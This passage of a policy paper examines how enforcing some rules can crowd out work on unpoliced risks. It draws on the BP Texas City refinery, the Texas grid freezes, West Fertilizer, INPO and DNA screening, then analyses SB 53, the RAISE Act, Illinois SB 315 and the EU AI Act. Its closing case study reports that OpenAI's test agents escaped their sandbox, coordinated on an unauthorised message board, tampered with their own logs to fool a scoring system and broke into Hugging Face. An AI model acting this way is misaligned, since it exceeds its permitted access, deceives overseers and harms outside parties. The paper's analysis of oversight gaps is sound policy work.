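OSHA probably didn't cause this imbalance. In the 20 years before the explosion, it collected only $77,860 in penalties from the refinery, one of the country's largest, or less than $4,000 a year. A likelier cause is that injuries are easy to count and BP rewarded managers for reducing them. Until 2003, bonuses at Texas City also depended on completing process-safety repairs and other fixes. BP then removed that measure, and the completion rate fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of the teacher predicts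 this kind of shift, but here the employer, not a regulator, changed the reward.

The history of the blowdown drum is a better test of whether other rules drew effort away. In 1991 planners at Amoco, which then owned the refinery, proposed getting rid of blowdown stacks. A year later Amoco decided not to fund the work separately because no regulation was likely to require it in the foreseeable future. OSHA cited the refinery in 1992 over relief valves on another unit and suggested a flare as one remedy. Amoco contested the citation, OSHA withdrew it in a settlement, and no inspector came back to check. In 2002, engineers designing a flare line for a neighbouring unit asked whether to make it big enough for this one too. The refinery manager said no, which saved $150,000.

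An environmental rule then nearly led BP to fix the problem. In 2002, BP began a project to meet federal limits on benzene in waste, and considered sending the drum's discharge to a flare as part of it. As the estimated cost rose from $6 million to $89 million, managers narrowed the project to what the benzene limit required. The rule exempted emergency releases, so BP could comply without changing the drum.

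A flare is a shared control, the kind that can let enforcement of one rule help with another risk, but BP found a cheaper way to comply with the benzene rule. The rule doesn't seem to have crowded out a flare, because the refinery's owners had turned down similar projects for a decade before it. Without the rule, BP might not have considered a flare in 2002.

An internal BP study found that capital spending on health, safety, environmental protection and safe operation fell by 78 percent between 1992 and 2002. In 1999 alone, BP cut the money for safe operation and for meeting legal requirements by 45 percent. These cuts also suggest that enforcement was not pulling money out of process safety, because if it had been, spending on legal duties should have held up while the rest fell. However, environmental rules may have taken some of a very tight budget. When the refinery's spending did rise,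 between 2000 and 2002, the increase went mainly to emergency repairs and to new energy and environmental projects.

A second inquiry, by the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), covered all five of BP's American refineries. The Baker Panel, as it is usually called, found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for good process safety. BP's process-safety audits mainly checked whether a refinery had the systems that the law required, not whether those systems worked. The panel also thought that head office had overloaded refinery staff with too many initiatives, which may have hurt process safety. In this case BP, rather than a regulator, created the competition for staff's attention.

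CSB blamed budget cuts, while the Baker Panel said it lacked the information to tell whether BP had ever deliberately withheld funds from safety projects to save money. The panel's mandate excluded assigning blame or looking for the causes of the explosion, so CSB's finding deserves more weight on this point.

### The Texas power grid

In February 2011 a freeze knocked out power plants in Texas and the Southwest, and grid operators had to cut off customers to keep the system running. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, investigated. They advised plant owners to maintain the heating cables and insulation on their pipes, build windbreaks and train staff for winter, but no authority required owners to do so.

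Ten years later, a worse freeze cut power to more than 4.5 million people in Texas. At least 210 people died, most of them because of the outages. According to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), frozen equipment caused 44 percent of the generator failures across Texas and neighbouring states. Fuel problems, mostly a shortage of natural gas, caused another 31 percent.

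The 2011 advice produced winter plans more reliably than it produced plants that worked in the cold. Only 7 percent of the generating units on the main Texas grid had no winter plan in 2021, and some owners had recently added heating cables and shelters. But 81 percent of the freeze-related failures in the region happened at temperatures that the unit was supposed to withstand. FERC quoted its chairman as saying "Those recommendations were not acted on," which is a little too strong.

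Regulators did enforce rules about what to do once power ran short. Grid operators had to have emergency plans and train their staff, and local power companies had to be able to disconnect customers quickly. These preparations helped early on 15 February, when demand exceeded supply and pulled down the grid's frequency. If the frequency had stayed that low for nine minutes, plants producing 17,000 megawatts could have shut themselves off, which might have blacked out the whole Texas grid. Operators cut enough demand to bring it back up after a little over four minutes.

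The emergency rules probably didn't draw effort away from winterisation, because the two jobs mostly belonged to different companies. Grid operators and local power companies handled the emergency, while plant owners were responsible for their own pipes. A better explanation is that winterisation didn't pay, so plant owners would have neglected it even without the emergency rules. *Root Causes and Fallout from the Deadly Texas Power Failure of 2021* (Hirs, 2022) links the failure to invest after 2011 to wholesale electricity prices that were too low for generators in eight of the ten years before the disaster.

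Texas then made winterisation compulsory, and its legislature raised the maximum penalties. Under the state's rule, described in ERCOT's *Weatherization* (2025), power plants must finish winter preparations by 1 December and keep them in place all season. ERCOT, the company that runs the grid, inspects the plants. Power Magazine reported that it visited 302 generating units in December 2021. Units it inspected that month accounted for 85 percent of the electricity lost to outages in the February storm, according to Brownwood News (2021).

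Compliance seems to have improved quickly. When inspectors find a problem, ERCOT can set a "cure period", a deadline for fixing it. *Weatherization Overview* (Kezell, 2026) lists 75 cure periods in the winter of 2022–23, or about one for every ten inspections. The number fell to 12 the next winter, then to 5, and then to none in 509 inspections in 2025–26. Inspectors may have become more lenient, but the plants also did better in storms.

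The first cold spell after the rule, in early 2022, was mild, and the energy consultant Alison Silverstein told Utility Dive that it did not test whether Texas could survive another freeze like the one in 2021. A harder test came that December. ERCOT's *December 2022 Cold Weather Operations Public Report* (2023) reports weather-related outages at only 4 of the 255 units that ERCOT had inspected beforehand. That count leaves out uninspected units and failures with other causes. In the January 2024 storm, coal and gas outages peaked at about 7,000 MW, roughly half the December 2022 peak, according to E&E News.

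Texas also had enough power throughout Winter Storm Fern in January 2026. Analysts cited in Latitude Media's *Armed with new batteries and winterized plants, ERCOT survives Fern* gave the mandates part of the credit.

Texas had also added batteries and a new market system. ERCOT (2026) estimates that large customers, including oil and gas companies and cryptocurrency miners, cut their demand by about 9,000 MW during Fern, and that the Monday peak would otherwise have been 84,558 MW. Winterisation therefore achieved less than the lack of blackouts suggests. The outage counts at inspected plants are better evidence of its effect, because lower demand doesn't prevent pipes from freezing.

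The 2021 disaster itself could also have frightened plant owners into action. The 2011 freeze is some evidence against this, because it was a scandal followed only by advice, and too little changed. But unplanned outages across the affected regions were more than four times as large in 2021, so that disaster probably would have persuaded some owners without any new rule.

The rest of the country offers a rough comparison with Texas. The December 2022 storm forced grid operators in the Southeast to cut off 5,400 MW of demand, according to Power Magazine, while Texas avoided emergency cuts. Mandatory federal winter standards did not take effect until April 2023. Since then, outages outside Texas have also been smaller than in December 2022, though FERC reports that the storms of early 2026 still brought the system "close to the edge". Texas got its mandate first and improved first, as we would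 expect if enforcement helped. However, storms differ, and the eastern grid is far larger than the Texas grid.

The enforcer probably made a difference, though nobody can say how much of the improvement it caused. It is also unclear whether plant owners cut back on other work to winterise their plants. The outage figures would show this only if the neglected work also affected performance in the cold.

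### West Fertilizer

On 17 April 2013 a fire at the West Fertilizer Company, a small farm supplier in West, Texas, set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders. The company had stored the fertiliser in wooden bins inside a wooden building without sprinklers.

OSHA's process-safety standard and a similar EPA rule aim to prevent chemical disasters, but neither listed ammonium nitrate. The EPA rule did cover the company's tanks of ammonia, a toxic gas, so the company had to file a plan for a leak. An older OSHA rule on explosives included some requirements for storing ammonium nitrate, but OSHA had rarely applied it to fertiliser dealers and had last inspected the company in 1985.

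The company did not put much effort into ammonia, so the ammonia rules are unlikely to have crowded out work on ammonium nitrate. In 2006 the EPA fined it $2,300 for failing to keep its ammonia plan up to date. It appears to have been a small company that did little about either hazard.

The rules may also have done harm by influencing which chemicals firms worried about. A farm supplier that has to plan for an ammonia leak, but hears nothing about ammonium nitrate, could reasonably conclude that ammonium nitrate is safe. In the two-risk model, this would lower $v_b$, the value the firm places on the unpoliced work, even though that work didn't compete with anything. But nothing in the public record shows that the owners reasoned this way.

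One insurer tried to enforce its safety recommendations, and dropped the company a few years before the explosion after it failed to follow them. Another insurer then took over with only $1 million of liability cover, and the explosion did well over $100 million in damage. An insurer can pressure a firm only if the firm can't easily find a less demanding insurer, and a policy this small gives the insurer little reason to look closely at the firm's safety.

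### Nuclear operators and DNA makers

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the utilities' chief executives, so a chief executive whose plant is badly run knows that the others have seen its grade.

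Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the utilities' main motive, their belief that another serious accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry. Federal law also requires every reactor operator to contribute to the victims' compensation after a large accident. The utilities' joint insurer considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO, so INPO reviews every plant.

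INPO has relied, though, on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close plants. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the utility's directors, and the company's top managers soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the regulator had acted.

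Peer inspection was also easier for the utilities than it would be for AI developers. In the 1980s most of them were local monopolies, so they lost nothing by letting another company's engineers inspect their operations. An AI developer would have to show its unreleased models to direct competitors.

Companies that make DNA to order have relied on voluntary screening. A customer could use their products to build a dangerous virus, so in 2009 several of the largest companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In 2010 the US government recommended similar screening but did not require it.

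DNA suppliers have motives similar to those of the nuclear utilities, but weaker. An attack using mail-order DNA would hurt every supplier's reputation and probably bring strict rules. But investigators might never trace the DNA to the company that sold it, and suppliers have no shared fund for victims. Screening also costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it has an advantage.

The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80 percent of the world's capacity. That is a high share for a voluntary scheme, but it gives less than 80 percent protection, because someone planning an attack can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Screening can also fail. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them.

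Even so, these companies did a good deal of work on a catastrophic risk before any agency required it, so $v_b$ can be well above zero for a risk that no agency polices. Enforcement of other rules could therefore have crowded out some of this work, but nobody seems to have studied whether it did.

### Why disasters are a biased sample

Texas City and West Fertilizer are famous because they exploded, so they make neglect look more common than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plants neglect a serious hazard, and each of these has a 2 percent chance of a disaster every year, compared with 0.1 percent at each of the others. On average, there will be 2 disasters a year at the neglectful plants and 0.9 at the others, so the 10 percent of plants that are neglectful will have about 70 percent of the disasters.

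Investigators also know the outcome when they review the evidence. A search through 30,000 documents at almost any old refinery would turn up overdue repairs and rejected proposals, and after an explosion these look like warnings. People study the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents because something went wrong, so the same caution about hindsight applies.

The Baker Panel partly avoids this problem because it also examined four BP refineries that had not exploded. It found complacency about serious process risks at all of them, but also large differences between refineries. The workforce at Cherry Point, for example, was much more open and trusting than the one at Texas City. But the panel was reviewing BP because of a disaster, so its five refineries are weak evidence about the rest of the industry. The Texas grid figures are more representative, since they cover generators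 that kept running as well as those that froze. The INPO case is biased in the opposite direction, because people write about it as a success.

Relying on accident investigations could make crowding out seem more or less common than it is. An investigator who finds that managers were focused on lowering injury rates before an explosion may be too quick to blame that focus, when the same managers would have neglected the equipment anyway. But a refinery could also move its best engineers from process safety to a regulator's complaint and, by luck, not explode. No one would then investigate, so the clearest cases of crowding out might never be discovered.

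## What agencies can enforce against frontier AI developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about catastrophic AI risk, and the European Union has rules for the most capable general-purpose models. State attorneys general can also sue AI companies under much older laws on consumer protection and public nuisance. How far agencies can police a risk under each law depends mostly on what the law requires developers to do.

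### Three kinds of duty

A law can require a developer to publish a safety plan, to follow its published plan, or to keep a risk below some level. The paper mills' water permits set a level by limiting how much of a pollutant each mill may release. A law that only makes developers publish a plan and follow it lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

Suppose one developer promises to test every model for deception before using it internally, and another promises only to consider such a test. If each then skips the test for one model, only the first developer has broken its promise and the law, although neither model was tested. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer to promise less.

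None of the three state laws sets a level of risk:

| Law | Publish a plan | Follow the plan | Keep risk below a level |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York RAISE Act | From 2027 | From 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | From 2028 | From 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act | Mainly through a voluntary code | Mainly through a voluntary code | Developers must "mitigate" risks, but the Act names no level |
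| Consumer and nuisance law | No | Breaking a public promise may count as deception | Courts decide what is reasonable |

There are decent reasons to start with plans. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right first step because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A legal limit on the chance that a model will escape its developer's control would also be very hard to enforce, because there is no agreed way to measure that chance as a laboratory measures the solids in a mill's wastewater.

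### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53, California's law, is the only one of the three already in force. Its full text, which the archive AGORA reproduces, lists ten topics that a large developer's safety framework must cover, including how the developer decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous and how it manages the risk that a model in internal use will get around oversight. The developer can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the state can hold it only to the current version.

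A large developer also has to summarise its tests for catastrophic risk when it releases a new model, and it must not make materially misleading statements about such risks. Only the attorney general can sue over a violation, for at most $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, which has revenue of just over $500 million a year. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

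California's legislature wrote in the law's preamble that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no section of the law requires them to do so.

Singer and colleagues describe California's approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. The statute gives the state limited means to check, however. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports but can't demand access to a model. The attorney general could demand internal records through a lawsuit, but the state first needs a reason to suspect a violation.

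That reason may come from an employee. The law protects staff who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, even when the company has broken no rule. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such warnings and share the warnings with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This could regularly put catastrophic risk on a board's agenda, where it would otherwise compete with lawsuits for attention.

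New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes most of the same duties as California's law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an amendment cut these figures from $10 million and $30 million.

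New York will also have a new office in its Department of Financial Services, with power to write rules and ask for more information. From January, no large developer may build or run a frontier model in the state without filing a statement with this office. This filing requirement resembles a licence, but the statement lists owners, addresses and contacts, and contains no evidence that a model is safe. A developer that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

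The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same maximum penalties as New York's law. From 2028 it also requires a yearly audit, which WSGR Data Advisor calls the first such requirement in an American state AI law. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and can see whatever the job reasonably requires, including passages the developer has redacted from its public documents. The developer must then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

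An audit should make it harder for a developer to skip a promised test unnoticed. But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework can pass. BP's process-safety audits had a similar flaw.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

All three states use the same four categories of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
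2. A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three categories require actual harm. If a foreign government stole the weights of the most capable model in the world, the theft alone would not fall into any of them. If a model escaped its developer's control and did $900 million of damage without hurting anyone, that would not qualify either, because property damage must exceed $1 billion to count as catastrophic. The developer would have to report the incident only if the model's behaviour also met the conditions on deception.

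Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that this threshold is far too high for a duty that takes so little work. A report requires little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. The public would usually know about a disaster on this scale anyway.

The deception category is the only one that can apply before anyone is hurt, but all of its conditions must be met. Suppose a developer asks a model to repair some software, and the model switches off the log of its own actions and then reports that everything is normal. That is probably deception, and nobody was testing for it. The developer still has to decide whether the episode demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena point out that deciding this often requires the investigation that a report is supposed to start.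 They doubt, for example, that the category clearly covered the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents.

The developer is the first to judge whether an incident must be reported. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. A developer that monitors its models less will discover less deception and have less to report, so the rule doesn't reward closer monitoring.

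### Summaries of internal-use risk

California also collects some information about internal use before anything goes wrong. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They use a confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. In New York and Illinois, the agency must agree to any alternative schedule.

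The office can't do much with what it learns. SB 53 requires it to review incident reports but not the summaries, and gives it no power to order a change. Its yearly public report, which starts in January 2027, covers only incidents. The clause on passing information to the legislature or the federal government covers incidents and employees' reports but not the summaries. Arnold and Llerena criticise restrictions of this kind because the federal government is the most likely to act on a threat to national security. New York's version lets its office share the summaries with other government bodies.

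The word "any" also limits the duty to assessments the developer has made. A developer that assesses a model four times and finds once that the model disabled its monitoring has to summarise that finding, while a rival that made no assessments has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty tied to assessments rewards companies for skipping them unless the law sets a minimum. SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring the developer to describe in its framework how it assesses internal use, and to follow that framework. But the developer still chooses how often and how thoroughly to assess.

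### The European Union

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes. In the most serious cases it can take a model off the European market, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

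The European Commission's *Article 101* (2026) sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to developers that refuse to provide information or access to a model and to those that break the main rules. Christoph estimates that 3 percent of turnover is more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, which is thousands of times California's maximum penalty for a single violation.

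Article 55 of the Act contains the main safety duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from the most capable models and could spread widely. Developers have to test these models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models adequately secure against intruders. The article doesn't specify how much developers must reduce the risks. The Commission could decide this case by case, by ordering a particular measure or by making a developer's own offer binding.

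A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. It asks them to set their own criteria for acceptable risk and use these when deciding whether to go ahead with a model. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta hasn't, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Christoph expects companies outside the code to receive more requests for information.

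The main gap is internal use. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the duties in Article 55 begin once a model is on the market. Those duties cover risks from a model's development as well as its use, so the Commission can probably ask how a developer handled a model before putting it on the market. A model that the developer never puts on the market seems to fall outside them.

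The Commission also has few people for this work. Soares reports that its AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. In August it took its first regulatory step under the Act, sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

With so few staff, the office has to choose which risks to examine first. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group, told Soares that cyber risks could be a good place to start, but that the office shouldn't ignore loss of control just because nobody had seen a "warning shot". OSHA made that kind of mistake when it chose sites to inspect by their injury rates.

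Fines may also take a while. The Commission's rules for very large online platforms began to apply in August 2023, and within months it opened a case against X, formerly Twitter. Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, although platforms took the rules more seriously once they began receiving requests for information. If AI developers react the same way, such requests could draw more of their attention to enforcement long before the Commission fines anyone.

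### Consumer protection, nuisance and child safety

The eight states' suits against OpenAI are based on state consumer-protection laws, which forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. Total penalties under these laws can be very large because each violation is penalized separately. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

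This helps to explain why an attorney general is probably the enforcer a chatbot company is most likely to face. The attorney general would have to prove about 100 separate violations of SB 53, even at the maximum penalty for each, to match the expected penalty of about $100 million in the earlier example.

Child-safety rules can apply before anyone is hurt. New York's *General Business Law* now requires operators of AI companions, chatbots that simulate a personal relationship, to have a procedure for responding when a user talks about suicide. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day an operator lacks one. A state can check for compliance by opening an account and typing a few messages, but it has no comparable way to check a model that only the developer's staff can use.

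A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something that everyone has a right to, such as clean air or safe streets. A court can order whoever causes it to stop or to pay to repair the harm, with no fixed limit on the amount. Courts can sometimes stop a nuisance before it happens, but a state would need good evidence that the harm was coming, which is hard to get when a developer is using a model internally.

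SB 53 leaves these older laws in place, so a developer that complies with it can still face a consumer or nuisance suit. Courts have not settled how far these laws apply to a developer's internal testing, but California's November 2026 suit over the Hugging Face intrusion may help settle that question.

### The federal position

Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of frontier models. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims about AI, as it can for any product, but no federal agency has general power to inspect a developer's models for catastrophic risk. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing several departments and security agencies to manage AI risks more actively. WSGR Data Advisor describes the order as consistent with the administration's preference for voluntary cooperation with companies.

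An earlier executive order targeted state AI rules. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review. By July 2026 the federal government had not challenged New York's law or California's, though WSGR Data Advisor said Illinois's audit requirement might make its law a likelier target. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress preempted the state laws without replacing them, California would lose its only regular source of information about how developers use their models internally.

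### Which risks have an enforcer

In 2026, one researcher tried to measure how much of AI governance anyone can enforce. The researcher scored 21 documents, including laws, international declarations and companies' own safety policies, on how they treat 29 types of risk. A document scored 0 if it didn't mention a risk and 3 if it had specific provisions backed by audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body. Grouping the risks into eight areas gave 168 combinations of document and area. In 58 percent of these, the document did not address the area. Only 2 percent, or about three combinations, reached the top score, almost all of them in the EU's AI Act and the EU's law on online platforms.

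The 2 percent figure is a poor measure of how free developers are to neglect a risk. It rests on one person's judgements, and another reader might have scored the same clauses differently. It also depends on which documents were chosen, because a declaration or a company policy can't impose a legal penalty. Adding ten more declarations would lower the figure without weakening any law. A single strong law can also be enough to police a risk, however many other documents omit it.

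Long-term alignment research, which concerns much more capable future models, has even less protection than work on today's internal models. A developer could close its whole alignment team without breaking any of these laws, unless its framework promised to keep one. The state laws could also draw people away from this research, because the staff who can assess a model for a quarterly summary may be those who would otherwise study how to control its successors.

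In the table below, "partly policed" means an authority can act on part of the problem, such as a broken promise, or can act on the hazard itself only in Europe. The state maximums are for a single violation.

| Risk or safety work | Status | Who can act, and on what duty | Before harm? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot harm to children and other users | Policed | State attorneys general, on unfair or deceptive conduct and child-safety rules | Yes, but suits often follow an injury | Adds up per violation or per day |
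| Misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Policed | State attorneys general, on the duty not to mislead | Yes | $1 million in California; up to $3 million in New York and Illinois from 2027 |
| Weapons help, cyberattacks or loss of control involving a released model | Partly policed | European Commission, on the duty to mitigate; states, on the developer's own plan | Yes in Europe; in the states, only if the developer breaks its plan | 3% of turnover or €15 million in Europe; state maximums as above |
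| Theft of a released model's weights | Partly policed | European Commission, on adequate security; states, on the developer's own plan | Yes in Europe; in the states, only if the developer breaks its plan | Same as for other risks from released models |
| Internal use of an unreleased model | Partly policed | State attorneys general, on promised tests and required summaries | Only for a broken promise or a missing or misleading report | State maximums as above |
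| Loss of control of an unreleased model | Unpoliced, apart from promised tests | No agency can inspect the model or order changes to it | No | None for the hazard itself |
| Long-term alignment research | Unpoliced | Nobody, unless the developer's plan promises it | No | None |

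## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well the models could hack, and the agents were mostly trying to learn how to fool the test's scoring system. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Those counts come from METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI allowed to study the agents' records.

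Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the day after.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a security alert on 27 June, after which the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. In early July, the security team repaired the affected software and the tests resumed. The people leading the repair didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

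### Protections on the product but not on the test

OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. In its first statement on the intrusion, OpenAI (2026) said it did this to measure the most the models could do. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 hacking problems, but a filter blocks 50 of its solutions. A test with the filter on would give a score of 10, even though someone who got around the filter could use the model to solve 60.

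The test also ran without the standing instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adding them can make a model over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure in the same test.

OpenAI also didn't run its monitoring software on the tests that led to the intrusion. The software reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and OpenAI used it on many of its largest training runs and on most of its internal use of coding agents. OpenAI estimates that monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But the estimate is for the system in use in late August, which had the benefit of hindsight, so the July version might have done worse.

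No agency had clear power to inspect the test beforehand. The European Commission's enforcement powers began only in August, and they may not cover the model that did most of the hacking, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

### Why nobody had to report it

Two California Assembly committees held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August. A legislator asked whether the state had received any reports under SB 53, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services replied that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold". He said the state knew about it, and about similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, because the companies had chosen to disclose them. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity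 incident at an AI company reportable.

The intrusion hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the law's deception category could have covered it. Arnold and Llerena examined that category's conditions in July and found each of them uncertain.

The first is deception. When Arnold and Llerena were writing, the public record didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide anything, so the agents might just have used every available means to solve the problem. On 26 August, METR and Redwood reported that the agents had made a large effort to tamper with the logs of their own actions, which was probably deception. But the agents did it to fool the test's scoring system, and a court might not count that system as one of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring".

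The deception must also happen outside a test designed to produce it. Arnold and Llerena think the intrusion arguably met this condition. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That description seems too broad, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI.

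They consider the last condition the hardest to meet, because the incident must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The damage was small and far from mass death. But OpenAI itself called the intrusion a "warning shot" and wrote that current models could cause loss-of-control incidents. A regulator could reasonably have treated that as evidence of increased risk.

Snow answered 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings, so the state may have judged the incident without the best evidence of deception. The reporting rule gives a developer 15 days to report, but investigators needed more than a month to establish what the agents had done.

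Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that the state would probably learn more from the companies' voluntary disclosures than from SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits, and an audit might have found the gap in monitoring.

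### California's lawsuit

Enforcers did act after the intrusion, but under older and more general laws. *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack* (Whitford, 2026) reported in early August that 15 Republican attorneys general had opened an inquiry. Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena later that month, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November.

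The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. California still has to prove its main allegations:

- OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It protected its public models, but "deliberately omits or removes" those protections during training and experiments.
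- It assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped.
- It lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California says OpenAI admitted this to the attorney general's office.
- It broke its own internal policies because its culture put growth ahead of safety.
- It obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

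OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He also said that OpenAI had published technical reports and strengthened safeguards, and that it would keep working with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The reply has some force, since Anthropic and Meta have reported similar break-ins. But even a common problem can be one that a careful company would have caught. OpenAI has conceded that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

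Fines may threaten OpenAI less than the other remedies California is seeking. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation and held both named OpenAI entities responsible, the fines would total $400,000. Counting every customer who was misled would make the total much larger. California is also asking the court to take away profits from the risky practices and order OpenAI to change them.

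A company can reduce its exposure to a deception claim by promising less, as with SB 53, but the surest defence against the nuisance claim is to run safer tests, because that claim concerns the danger itself. If California wins an order on the nuisance claim, a court will be able to police at least some of OpenAI's internal testing before it harms anyone else. For now, the suit mostly shows managers that an internal test can lead to litigation once it has hurt an outsider.

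### What OpenAI disclosed and what it asked for

No law clearly required OpenAI to admit its part in the intrusion, but it did so one day after making the connection. It later disclosed that its agents had used accounts on four other services during the incident. It also gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. This was more than Arnold and Llerena would have expected an SB 53 report to contain.

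But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and begun investigating it, so OpenAI may have expected the truth to come out anyway. An incident that no victim has publicised is a better test of voluntary disclosure. Mission Local notes that OpenAI had not disclosed a May incident, in which agents hijacked a German website, before Reuters linked it to the company.

Voluntary disclosure can also hurt a company. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A developer watching the California case may decide to look less hard for its own incidents or describe them more vaguely.

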